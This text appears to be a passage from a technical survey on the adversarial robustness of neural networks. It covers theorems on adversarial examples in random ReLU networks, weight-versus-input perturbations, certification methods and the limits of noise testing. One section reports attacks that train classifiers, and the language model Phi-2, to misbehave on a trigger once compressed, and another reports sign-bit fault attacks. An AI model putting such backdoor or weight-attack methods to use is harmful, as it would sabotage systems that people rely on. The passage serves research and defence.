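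Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind for the Euclidean norm. An earlier theorem by other researchers allowed only a few input entries to change, but by any amount. Daniely and Schacham assumed a fixed depth and rapidly shrinking layers, each with a vanishing fraction of the units in the one before. Their proof allows the gradient to change as long as it stays away from zero. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices with the inactive units removed. A random matrix with far more columns than rows cannot shrink it by more than a constant factor, even with many columns missing. Few units switch off near the input, because a clearly active unit would have to change by a fixed amount to do so. Moving downhill for a distance of order √ln(d) therefore flips the label with high probability.

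The assumption that layers shrink excludes many practical networks, which often have more hidden units than inputs. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed this assumption for one hidden layer and showed that a single step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. In a wide network, the gradient is nearly constant because few units switch on or off. Suppose an input of length 100 moves by 1 at right angles to itself, in a direction chosen without looking at the weights. The input turns by 0.01 radians, so each unit has a 0.01/π, or 0.3%, chance of switching. With 10,000 hidden units, about 32 switch, and the gradient changes by about 8% of its length.

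The actual step does depend on the weights, so the proof has to control every direction at once. It does this with a grid of points, which must be finer for wider networks. This limits the width to about exp(d^0.24), or roughly 9,000 units for d = 10,000 if the constants are 1. Bubeck and colleagues also note that one direction works for every input, although its sign depends on the input. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's output weight. We estimate that using it instead of the gradient makes the required change only √2 times as long.

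Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, whose widths no longer have to shrink. They split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and bounded each term using the narrowest layer before it. This works because a ball of inputs can be covered with fewer grid points after it has passed through a narrow layer. The theorem applies only to very large networks. With one hidden layer, the proof requires the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, to exceed the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. This requires more than 10⁷⁰⁰ units even if the other constant is 1.

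The limits on width were puzzling, because very wide random networks approach well-understood behaviour as width goes to infinity, and there is no obvious reason why they should become robust as they get wider. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit for any fixed depth. They proved that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than proving this for every direction. The hidden values at x depend only on the part of each weight vector that lies along x, so knowing those values leaves the other parts as random as before. This let them directly calculate the output after the gradient step, without a grid.

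All these results concern fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional ReLU networks with an argument that does not involve linearity. Rotating the input to a random first layer is statistically equivalent to drawing new weights. A random network therefore gives each label to a sizeable share of the rotated versions of x, and by concentration of measure, nearly every version is close to one with the other label. This proves that adversarial examples exist but does not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel found them with a single gradient step, at a relative distance of order 1/√d, but only for smooth activation functions. They conjecture that the same holds for ReLU.

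These results hold for any fixed nonzero input, and so for most inputs from any distribution, unlike the concentration theorems about data. The fragility comes from the weights, so it can occur even when a robust classifier exists for the same data.

### How steep a random network can be

How close the nearest error can be depends on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the output anywhere. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined it up to a constant factor for random ReLU networks without biases. They scale the weights so that inputs of length 1 give outputs of order 1, and require each of the L hidden layers to have at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL) units. The Lipschitz constant is then of order

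√(d ln(eL)) for Euclidean input changes, and d√(ln(eL)) for max-norm changes.

The slope at a typical input is already of order √d in the Euclidean norm. The steepest slope anywhere is larger by a factor of order √ln(eL), which is only about 2 for 20 layers. So if an output is of order 1, the nearest input that flips it cannot be much closer than the theorems above already guarantee. An earlier upper bound on the steepest slope, in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), grew exponentially with depth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra largely suggested the proof that the factor √ln(eL) is necessary, which Dirksen and colleagues checked and added in October 2026. With biases, the lower bound stays the same, but the known upper bound is larger.

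A steep slope does not guarantee a nearby error in very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that when depth grows polynomially with d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has the same sign everywhere. The slope at a typical input can still be of order √d, because the function can fluctuate rapidly by small amounts without reaching zero. Montanari and Wu add that a deep network must have nearby errors if it assigns each label to a substantial share of a high-dimensional sphere, although a single gradient step may not find them.

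### A fragile neighbourhood in weight space

People train networks before deploying them, so it matters whether training removes the fragility. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that it does not if the weights stay close enough to their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training, and study it because very wide networks can provably fit their data this way.

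The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and takes inputs of length 1:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ ReLU(wₛ·x).

Each weight vector wₛ starts as d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each aₛ is randomly 1 or −1 and stays fixed. Training may move each wₛ by a Euclidean distance of at most C₀/√m, for some constant C₀. By Theorem 3.1, for any given input, with high probability over the random start, every network in this neighbourhood changes its label after one gradient step of order 1/√d. This holds however the weights were trained, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves them outside the neighbourhood.

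The proof compares what the weight movement does to the output with what it does to the slope. Moving wₛ by C₀/√m changes that unit's value by at most C₀/√m, so all m units together change the output by at most

(1/√m) · m · (C₀/√m) = C₀.

The slope starts at about √(d/2), because about half of the units are active. Moving the weights changes the slope directly by at most C₀. It also switches on the order of √m of the m units on or off, which has little effect on the slope in a wide network.

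With d = 10,000, m = 10,000 and C₀ = 1, the output starts at about 0.6 in absolute value and the slope at about 71, so the label flips at a distance of about 0.008. In the most favourable case, training raises the output to 1.6 and lowers the slope to roughly 60. The distance then rises to about 0.026, still under 3% of the input's length. (This is our estimate from the terms in the proof, not a bound that Wang and colleagues state.)

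A corollary applies to any distribution of inputs of length 1. With high probability, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 0.9, meaning that at least 90% of inputs are misclassified or lie within about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, of a misclassified point. The result also holds for any network whose first-layer weights are a positive multiple of weights in the neighbourhood, since this rescaling does not change the labels.

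However, the theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and C₄ exp(d^0.24), where C₄ is an unspecified constant. For d = 10,000 inputs and C₄ = 1, the lower limit is four billion and the upper limit is about 9,000, so no width qualifies. The upper limit does not overtake the lower one until d reaches about three million, the number of inputs in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Montanari and Wu's method removes the upper limit for purely random weights, but they do not analyse trained weights.

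The random start also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied an idealised version of lazy training in which the network predicts a number instead of a label. They proved that stopping training early achieves the best possible rate of improvement under input changes, while training until the network fits noisy data exactly makes it vulnerable. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because Hou and colleagues keep d fixed as the number of training examples grows, and the constants in their bounds depend on d. Their network also starts as the difference of two subnetworks that cancel, so its output is zero before training instead of a random function. In the example above, starting this way would give a slope of at most roughly 11 after training, instead of 60 or more. The theorem of Wang and colleagues therefore does not rule out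 robust networks near such a start.

### How far the weights have to move

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units, using C₀ between 10 and 40, and stopped training if any unit left the neighbourhood. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped a label shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted, and was longer for larger C₀. The theorem covers none of these widths if C₄ is 1, so its limits on width probably reflect the proof technique more than the networks.

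They then trained networks adversarially, but moved the weights back into the neighbourhood after every step. With 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, the networks resisted small input changes, but adversarial accuracy fell to zero for changes just larger than 5/√d. For full-size images this is 0.18, or 18% of the image's length, which is a noticeable change. If the threshold stayed at 5/√d, it would be 5% at d = 10,000.

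Another test fixed the input change at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. When the limit was below about 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, adversarial accuracy quickly dropped to zero. Slightly above it, training produced networks that withstood every attack by projected gradient descent. With 1,000 hidden units, 25/√m is 0.79, and each weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so moving by about 3% of that length was enough to leave the fragile neighbourhood, at least on this easy task.

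An earlier analysis of adversarial training in wide networks relied on the assumption that a robust network exists near the initial weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false. Vardi and colleagues proved that full gradient training can converge to a fragile network, so moving further from the initial weights does not guarantee robustness either.

We can also infer little from results at initialisation about trained networks whose weights have moved far from their initial values. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports bounds on the Lipschitz constants of five fully connected ReLU networks of different depths. After training, both the upper and lower bounds rose with every layer beyond the second, but at initialisation the lower bounds did not. In a 2026 conference paper, Evangelidis and Krahmer bound the Lipschitz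 constant after lazy training for networks with smooth activation functions. Dirksen and colleagues leave the ReLU case for future work.

### What a weight change adds

Weight changes within the lazy neighbourhood barely raise or lower the slope. With C₀ = 1 and d = 10,000, they directly add at most 1 to a slope of 71. The worked example with 200 hidden units used a far larger change, 10% of the typical size of each first-layer weight, or a C₀ of about 141. Even that reduced the robustness radius only by a factor of 2.6.

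The same weight change does far more damage to a network that was robust beforehand. The interaction term adds 40 to the slope, an amount that depends on the output weights and the size of the weight change but not on the original first layer. Suppose that training has made the first layer ten times less sensitive to input changes, while the margin is still 1 and all the units stay active. Before the weight change, the slope is then 2.5 instead of 25, and the radius is 0.4 instead of 0.04. The weight change raises the slope to 42.5 and shrinks the radius by a factor of 17, to about 0.024. The original network's radius after the same change was 0.015, so the robustly trained network is now almost as fragile and has lost nearly all the benefit of that training.

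This is why the constructions matter most for networks deliberately made robust, such as the adversarially trained classifiers that Yu and colleagues attacked. The damage also depends on what makes the network robust. If the slope is 2.5 because the output weights are ten times smaller, and larger hidden values keep the margin at 1, the interaction term shrinks by the same factor and adds only 4 to the slope. The radius then falls from 0.4 to about 0.15, again a factor of 2.6.

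## How robustness to weight changes relates to robustness to input changes

Adversarial parameters leave the output at x₀ unchanged but cause adversarial behaviour at inputs near x₀. A weight change that does alter the output at x₀ can have exactly the same effect there as an input change. This is one reason to hope that a network that tolerates small weight changes will also tolerate small input changes.

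### An input change rewritten as a weight change

Suppose an input x changes by δ, so that the first layer computes W₁(x + δ) instead of W₁x. We get the same result if we leave the input alone and add to W₁ the matrix

Δ = W₁δxᵀ / ‖x‖².

Let W₁ be the first layer's weight matrix and δ a change to a nonzero input x. Define the weight change Δ = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖². Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², we get Δx = W₁δ, and so (W₁ + Δ)x = W₁(x + δ). Changing the weights by Δ therefore gives every hidden layer the same values as changing the input by δ. So for each adversarial input x + δ near x, there is a weight change that makes the network give the same output at x.

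The matrix Δ has rank one, and its spectral and Frobenius norms both equal ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖. In the worked example with 10,000 pixels and 200 hidden units, an input change of about 0.04 per pixel flips the label. It lowers the units that favour the correct class by about 0.3 and raises the others by about 0.1. If every pixel of x₀ is 0.5, the equivalent weight change is typically at most 0.00006 per weight. This is 0.6% of a typical weight, whereas the input change is about 8% of each pixel's value.

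A guarantee about weights therefore implies one about inputs. If no change to W₁ with a spectral norm below r flips the label of x, then no input change shorter than r‖x‖/‖W₁‖ flips it either, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of W₁. In the example, r is about 0.063, which guarantees a Euclidean radius of 2.8, and the true radius is about 3.2.

With many inputs, the equivalence usually fails. If every input changes by the same δ, adding W₁δ to the first-layer biases reproduces the effect for all of them. But adversarial changes usually differ between inputs, and a single weight change Δ would have to satisfy Δxᵢ = W₁δᵢ for every input xᵢ. This is possible only if every linear relation among the inputs also holds among the vectors W₁δᵢ. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 entries each, so they satisfy at least 46,928 independent linear relations. If the input changes are chosen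 separately for each image, the vectors W₁δᵢ are unlikely to satisfy the same relations.

Shifting even two images with the same weight change Δ can require a much larger Δ than shifting either one alone. Suppose the images have length 50, lie 5 apart and must be shifted by u and −u in the hidden layer. For either image alone, a Δ with spectral norm ‖u‖/50 is enough. To produce both shifts, Δ must map the difference between the images, which has length 5, to 2u, so its spectral norm must be at least 2‖u‖/5, which is 20 times as large.

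### Flat minima

A flat minimum is a set of weights with a low training loss that small weight changes barely increase. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use the equivalence above to examine whether flatness makes a network robust. They treat all layers before the last as a fixed map from the input x to a list of features φ(x). An input change alters the features, and one can rewrite the new features as a change to the last layer's weights w.

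Their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, multiplies the squared size of w by the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For the usual cross-entropy loss and a single input, it equals

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. An input change of length d then raises the loss by at most

L²κd²/(2r²) + qL⁶d³/(24r³).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, r is a lower bound on the length of φ(x), and q is the number of weights in the last layer. A flatter network has a smaller first term, but the second term doesn't depend on κ, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even when κ is zero.

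The proof also drops a term proportional to the loss gradient, because the gradient vanishes at a minimum. The average gradient over the training set does vanish there, but the cross-entropy gradient for a single example vanishes only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct label (or all its features are zero). The bound is therefore less general than it looks.

A confident network can be flat without being robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights and any biases by 10 multiplies every score by 10 without moving the decision boundaries. For two classes and a margin of 1, this reduces κ by a factor of about 43 but leaves the robustness radius unchanged. Walter and colleagues used such rescaling in their experiments, mainly with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The loss of the flattened networks stayed almost constant at first along the path of a weak attack, then rose abruptly.

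Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness during a stronger attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the loss kept rising. The adversarial images ended up in flat regions where the network gave the wrong label with high confidence. They conclude that flatness gives local robustness around the points where it is measured, but not global robustness.

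In the worked example, the adversarial weight change alters neither the hidden values at x₀ nor the last layer, so κ at x₀ stays exactly the same, but the estimated radius can fall from 0.04 to 0.015. The bound remains valid because the weight change increases L, which κ does not include. When a whole dataset has unused directions, the training loss is exactly flat along the harmful weight change.

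### How large a harmful weight change must be

Evans and Tanner approach the problem from the other side and ask how small a weight change can be if it has to alter the output in a chosen way. Let z be the list of values entering a layer for one input, and let h be the required change in what the layer computes before its activation function. The smallest suitable weight change in the Frobenius norm is

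Δ* = hzᵀ / ‖z‖²,

which has size ‖h‖/‖z‖. With z = x and h = W₁δ, this is the matrix from the equivalence, so no smaller change to W₁ has the same effect on the hidden layer at x.

For several inputs, the theorem replaces zᵀ/‖z‖² with the pseudoinverse of the matrix of their z values. An exact solution exists only under the condition on linear relations described above. The theorem also assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that the desired scores determine h. ReLU layers are often not locally invertible, and the formula then gives only an upper bound on the smallest change.

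A second theorem of Evans and Tanner needs no invertibility and allows changes in several layers at once. Let L_θ be the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights, with both measured in the same p-norm. Any weight change that flips the label then has a size of at least

margin / (2^((p−1)/p) · L_θ).

The factor in the denominator arises because the margin is a difference of two scores. In the max norm, moving each score by half the margin in opposite directions is enough to make them equal, so the factor is 2. In the 1-norm, which sums the absolute values of the changes, splitting the movement between the two scores doesn't reduce the total, so the factor is 1.

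For the final layer, L_θ is a norm of the hidden values. In the worked example, the margin is 1 and each of the 200 hidden units has the value 0.5.

| Norm of the weight change | Factor | L_θ | Smallest change that removes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values (p = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Frobenius (p = 2) | √2 | 7.07 | 0.1 |
| Max norm (p = ∞) | 2 | 100 | 0.005 |

All three bounds are exact here. Changing a single output weight by 2 removes the margin, and so does lowering all 200 weights to the correct class by 0.005 while raising those to the rival by the same amount. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) independently derive the max-norm version in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*.

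In the first layer, where high dimension amplifies weight faults, changing every weight by 0.00005 is enough to remove the margin. The adversarial parameters in the same example used changes of 0.001, 20 times as large. No certificate at x₀ could cover every first-layer change of up to 0.001, because an ordinary weight fault within that bound flips the label.

Evans and Tanner checked their exact formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. They chose a target output that just flips the label, calculated the smallest change to each layer that would produce it, and then searched for changes by gradient descent. Every change they found that flipped the label was larger than the calculated minimum, though for the fourth layer the two were close (0.110 found, 0.104 calculated). The minimum applies only to the chosen target output, so a different wrong output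 could in principle need a smaller change. In a ten-layer linear network, spreading the change over more layers reduced its total size.

### Compression as a weight change

People often change a trained network's weights on purpose to make it smaller. Low-rank compression writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and keeps only those with the largest σᵢ. If the last layer loses some pieces, the margin falls by

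Σ σᵢ · (difference between uᵢ's entries for the two classes) · (vᵢ·z),

summed over the discarded pieces. The label flips if this exceeds the margin. An input is unaffected if z has no component along the discarded vᵢ, which act as unused directions for that input.

An attacker can train a network to misbehave once it is compressed. Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers to behave normally at full rank but to assign images with a white square to a chosen class after compression. The table gives the share of these images that the classifiers assigned to that class.

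| Network and dataset | Rank of last layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the square assigned to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 (full) | 85.9% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 (full) | 58.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 190 | 57.2% | 99.4% |

The square and the compression each have little effect alone, but together they almost always produce the wrong label. This resembles the interaction term, although the square is a visible pattern and the experiments do not measure local robustness. Testing the network before compression would miss the problem. The effect was less distinct in the language model Phi-2, where compression raised the attack's success rate from 45.5% to 86.0% but also reduced ordinary accuracy from 84.0% to 77.5%.

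The lower bound on harmful weight changes can in principle rule out such an attack if compression changes the weights little enough. Evans and Tanner tested this on one image and a ResNet18 prepared to misbehave after pruning, which sets small weights to zero. The margin was 2.55 and the estimated L_θ was about 564, so a weight change needed a Euclidean size of at least 0.0032 to be harmful. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, below this threshold. The label flipped only between 16% and 17% pruning, when the change was between 0.073 and 0.091, or 23 to 29 times the threshold.

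Evans and Tanner describe this threshold as provable under the model and assumptions, but they estimated L_θ from the slope at particular weights. A strict certificate needs an upper bound on the slope over all the weights in between. The slope barely varied across the pruning levels they tested, which is reassuring but does not prove that it is small elsewhere.

### A few weights that change a lot

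Hardware faults can change a few weights drastically rather than all of them slightly. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) studied flips of a weight's sign bit, which turn a weight θ into −θ. Two chosen flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, by 99.8%. For many networks, up to 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of change mattered much more than the number of weights changed.

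A max-norm bound describes such faults poorly. A bound that includes a sign flip of one weight of size 0.5 must also allow every other weight in the network to change by up to 1, and almost no network could be robust to that. A limit on the number of altered weights describes the faults better, but ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, which gives about 300 trillion pairs of weights to consider. These faults also ruin performance on ordinary inputs, so an accuracy test would reveal them.

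### Why two separate certificates do not add up

Suppose one certificate shows that no allowed weight change flips the label of x₀, and another shows that no allowed input change does. Both could be correct, yet an allowed weight change and an allowed input change could still flip the label when made together. Adding the largest margin losses from the two certificates does not bound the combined loss, because neither includes the interaction term.

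As an example, we return to the network with 10,000 inputs, but record each pixel as its difference from mid-grey and adjust the biases to match. The input x₀ is a low-contrast image whose entries have an average absolute value of 0.01. The hidden values are still 0.5 and the margin is still 1. Only first-layer weights may change, by at most γ = 0.001 each, and the input may change by at most ε = 0.02 per pixel.

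- A weight change alone moves each hidden unit by at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The absolute output-weight differences add up to 4, so the margin falls by at most 0.4.
- An input change alone lowers the margin by about 0.5, because the slope is about 25.
- Together, these losses would leave a margin of 0.1. But if the rows of the weight change line up with the worst input change, the interaction term lowers the margin by another 4 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 0.8.

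In this case the weight change barely affects x₀ itself, so the margin ends at about 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

The size of the gap depends on the image. Under a max-norm bound, the largest possible interaction term is εn/‖x₀‖₁ times the largest effect of the weight change alone. This ratio is ε divided by the average size of an input entry. It is 2 for the low-contrast image. For an image with pixels of 0.5 and ε = 0.03, it is 0.06, so the interaction term poses little risk to a network that passes a weight certificate at that image.

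### A joint bound for one hidden layer

We can close the gap by applying the weight bound to the changed input instead of to x₀. Let B be the largest loss of margin against a given rival class that input changes of up to ε can cause with the original weights. At x₀ + δ, a first-layer weight change moves each hidden unit by at most γ‖x₀ + δ‖₁, which is at most γ(‖x₀‖₁ + εn). The ReLU cannot enlarge this shift, and the output weights multiply it by at most |gᵢ|. The total loss of margin is therefore at most

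B + Σ|gᵢ| · γ(‖x₀‖₁ + εn).

If this bound is smaller than the margin for every rival class, no combination of first-layer weight changes and input changes flips the label. If the output weights may also change by γ, the bound grows by 2γ times the largest possible sum of the hidden values after both changes.

For the low-contrast image, the bound is 0.5 + 4 × 0.001 × 300 = 1.7, compared with the loss of 1.3 in the example. The bound certifies the image for weight changes of up to about 0.0004. In a large network, any proven upper bound on B can replace B.

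The joint bound of Tsai and colleagues is much looser because it uses Σ|gᵢ| · ε‖W₁‖∞ in place of B, as if one input change could push every hidden unit as far as possible in the harmful direction. In the example, this term is 4 × 0.02 × 100 = 8, while B is 0.5, so the bound cannot certify the image even if the weights do not change.

The version of the bound for deep networks multiplies together a similar factor for each layer. If each weight may change by up to 10% of the average entry in its layer's largest row, each hidden layer's factor grows by up to 10%. Over 20 hidden layers, this multiplies the input part of the bound by as much as 6.7. Some of this growth is real, as the chain of two-unit layers showed, but the bound assumes that the worst case occurs in every layer at once.

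Tsai and colleagues also attacked small MNIST networks by changing inputs and weights together to raise the loss. A network trained against input changes alone was less robust to weight changes than an ordinarily trained one. This is compatible with the equivalence at one input, because the equivalent weight change has size ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖, which depends on the scale of W₁. Dividing the first layer by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but makes the network ten times as sensitive to a first-layer change of fixed size. Differences in weight scale could explain some of the result, but Tsai and colleagues did not test this.

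Their attack also differs from a search for adversarial parameters because the altered network does not have to keep its accuracy. Some of the errors the attack caused were probably ordinary weight faults.

### Certified weight regions and reachable sets

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the weights can move without changing the predicted label of a fixed input. If a ReLU unit's input can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, they bound the unit's output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Combining these lines layer by layer gives upper and lower bounds on each class's score, and a bisection search finds the largest weight change for which these bounds show that the correct class still scores highest.

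The table compares their certified bounds with the changes that the fault sneaking attack of Zhao and colleagues made to a ten-layer MNIST network. Both are measured in the max norm.

| Layer changed | Certified bound | Change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The gap between the certified bound and the size of the attack's changes grows from a factor of about 9 in the last layer to about 21,000 in layer 7. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline of the certified bound to the linear approximations, which get looser with each layer they pass through. The attack's changes are larger than necessary because the attack is also designed to preserve the labels of other images, so the true threshold lies between the two.

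These certificates cover only the original input. However, when two layers change at once, the bounds of Weng and colleagues include the later layer's weight change multiplied by the uncertainty in the values that enter it. If that uncertainty comes from a change to the network's input instead of to an earlier layer's weights, this product is the interaction term εγn. The same method could therefore certify weight and input changes together.

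*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, tracks the full set of values that a layer can produce. It represents this set as a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the coefficients. For one changed layer and one fixed input, the representation is exact, because the layer's output depends linearly on its weights. In the worked example, two million independent weight changes reduce to 200 intervals, one for each hidden unit, without loss of precision. The method can also give each weight its own bound, which suits faults in known locations.

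In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared *ModelStar* with earlier methods on 100 MNIST images and a network with five hidden layers. They let the weights in the fourth layer change by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. *ModelStar* certified 69 images, compared with 13 for the method of Weng and colleagues. The remaining images may also be safe, because both methods can fail to certify a safe image when their bounds are too loose. The computation *ModelStar* needs rises steeply when the changed layers are wide or numerous.

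Tumlin and colleagues state that their software can also handle uncertain inputs and weights together, but this comparison kept the inputs fixed. When both vary, the interaction term multiplies two unknowns, so the layer's output is no longer linear in them and the exactness result does not apply. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar developed a related representation for ReLU networks whose weights and biases are intervals, which also gives an outer estimate instead of the exact set. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that complete verification against weight changes has its own computational difficulties. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that randomising the weights does not remove the difficulty of verifying input robustness.

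### Training against weight changes

Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, adds a step to adversarial training. After finding damaging input changes and before updating the weights, it temporarily moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss further. It was designed to narrow the gap between robustness on the training images and robustness on new ones. Tsai and colleagues, whose paper covers only weight changes, credit it with improving robustness to input changes on new data.

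The loss includes the interaction term because the temporary weight change acts on inputs that have already been changed. This may still not protect against adversarial parameters, for two reasons. First, the method chooses the input changes before it changes the weights, whereas adversarial parameters cause errors through an input change that matches the altered weights. Second, it doesn't require the weight change to preserve the labels of ordinary images. For an image with pixels of 0.5 and ε = 0.03, the direct effect of a weight change can be about 17 times as large as the interaction term, so the search for the worst weights is likely to find mostly changes that cause errors even on ordinary images.

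In their joint study, Tsai and colleagues trained networks adversarially with an added penalty based on their bound. The best network had about 24% more area under its curve of accuracy against attack strength than a network given ordinary adversarial training. This was a small network trained on MNIST. The penalty covered only the effect of weight changes at unmodified inputs, so the improvement doesn't show that the training reduced the interaction term.

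In a later analysis, Walter and colleagues found that flatter networks had wider regions of nearly constant loss around each input, but these regions were too small to prevent adversarial changes from flipping labels. They conclude that optimising for flatness helps but has not been enough for strong robustness. A more direct test of protection against adversarial parameters would be to train a network with adversarial weight perturbation, apply the optimised weight changes of Yu and colleagues, and measure its accuracy and adversarial accuracy.

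## What tests and verification of local robustness can establish

A network can classify test data accurately, keep its labels under random noise, and still have an adversarial input close to almost every image. Accuracy and resistance to random noise take little compute to test, but neither test establishes local robustness, which is a claim about every input within ε of an image.

In the worked example with 10,000 pixels, the altered network labels x₀ correctly with a margin of 1 but mislabels x₀ + εv, where every pixel moves by 0.03. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the margin typically changes by about 0.015 in the altered network and about 0.010 in the original. No realistic number of these random trials would reveal that the altered network has an adversarial input within 0.03 of x₀ and the original does not.

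### Why random noise misses nearby errors

Suppose the decision boundary is flat near an input, at a Euclidean distance ε. Noise crosses it only if the noise moves the input by at least ε in one particular direction. In n dimensions, noise of length δ typically moves the input by only about δ/√n in any given direction. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

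½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁹² if the noise can be twice as long as the distance to the boundary, and about one in ten million if it can be ten times as long.

They also measured the effect on trained networks. For three small-image datasets, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, and they added two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss until its label flipped, up to a Euclidean length of 5, and then tried 2,000 random changes on the images that this attack had flipped. The last three columns of the table give the share of those images that at least one random change flipped, for changes up to 2, 5 and 10 times as long as the attack.

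| Test images | Accuracy | Flipped by the attack | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

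The figures for pairs of classes are medians over several pairs. If all the images are equally sensitive, even the 40.6% for CIFAR-10 means that only about one random change in 4,000 succeeds.

Noise succeeded far more often than the formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, with noise five times as long as the attack, the formula gives a success probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per trial. One likely reason is that the attack tries only one direction, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and some images may lie much closer. The boundary may also curve towards the image. The experiments support the theorem's qualitative claim but not its numerical predictions.

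Sutton and colleagues define two kinds of stability. A classifier is ε-stable at x if no change to x of length up to ε flips the label. It is ε-stable with confidence υ if a random change, drawn from a stated distribution, keeps the label with probability at least υ. A noise test estimates υ. If 2,000 trials produce no errors, υ is at least 99.85% with 95% confidence, but there may still be an adversarial input within ε of x.

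Noise does expose the problem when the data lie almost on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analysed two classes that fill the two halves of a ball. In high dimension n, most points lie within about 1/√n of the flat face between the halves, and noise of a fixed length can move them about that far towards it. The chance of an error therefore does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. If a fixed gap separates the halves, the chance falls exponentially with the dimension. The cube construction is the extreme case, with data exactly on the boundary.

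Adding noise during training did not help much either. On CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks significantly less vulnerable to the attack.

### A guarantee against noise for deep networks

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved a guarantee for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Let N be the number of units, d the number of inputs and r the length of the noise. Let a be the distance from x to the nearest point where the label changes or any hidden unit switches on or off. Random noise of length r then keeps the label with a probability of at least

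1 − N e^(−a²d/2r²).

The region around x in which no unit switches and the label stays the same has at most N flat faces. Noise can change the label only by moving x across one of these faces, and in high dimension it rarely moves x far enough towards any given face.

In the worked example, the nearest switch is about 0.5 away. For noise of length 3, the theorem limits the chance of an error to less than 10⁻⁵⁷ in both the original and the altered network. Yet the altered network has an adversarial input at a distance of 2.5.

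The bound is less useful for large networks. With a million units and CIFAR-10 images, it gives no information unless the distance to the nearest switch is more than about 9.5% of the noise length, and with so many units that distance is probably much smaller. Kůrková also notes that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks.

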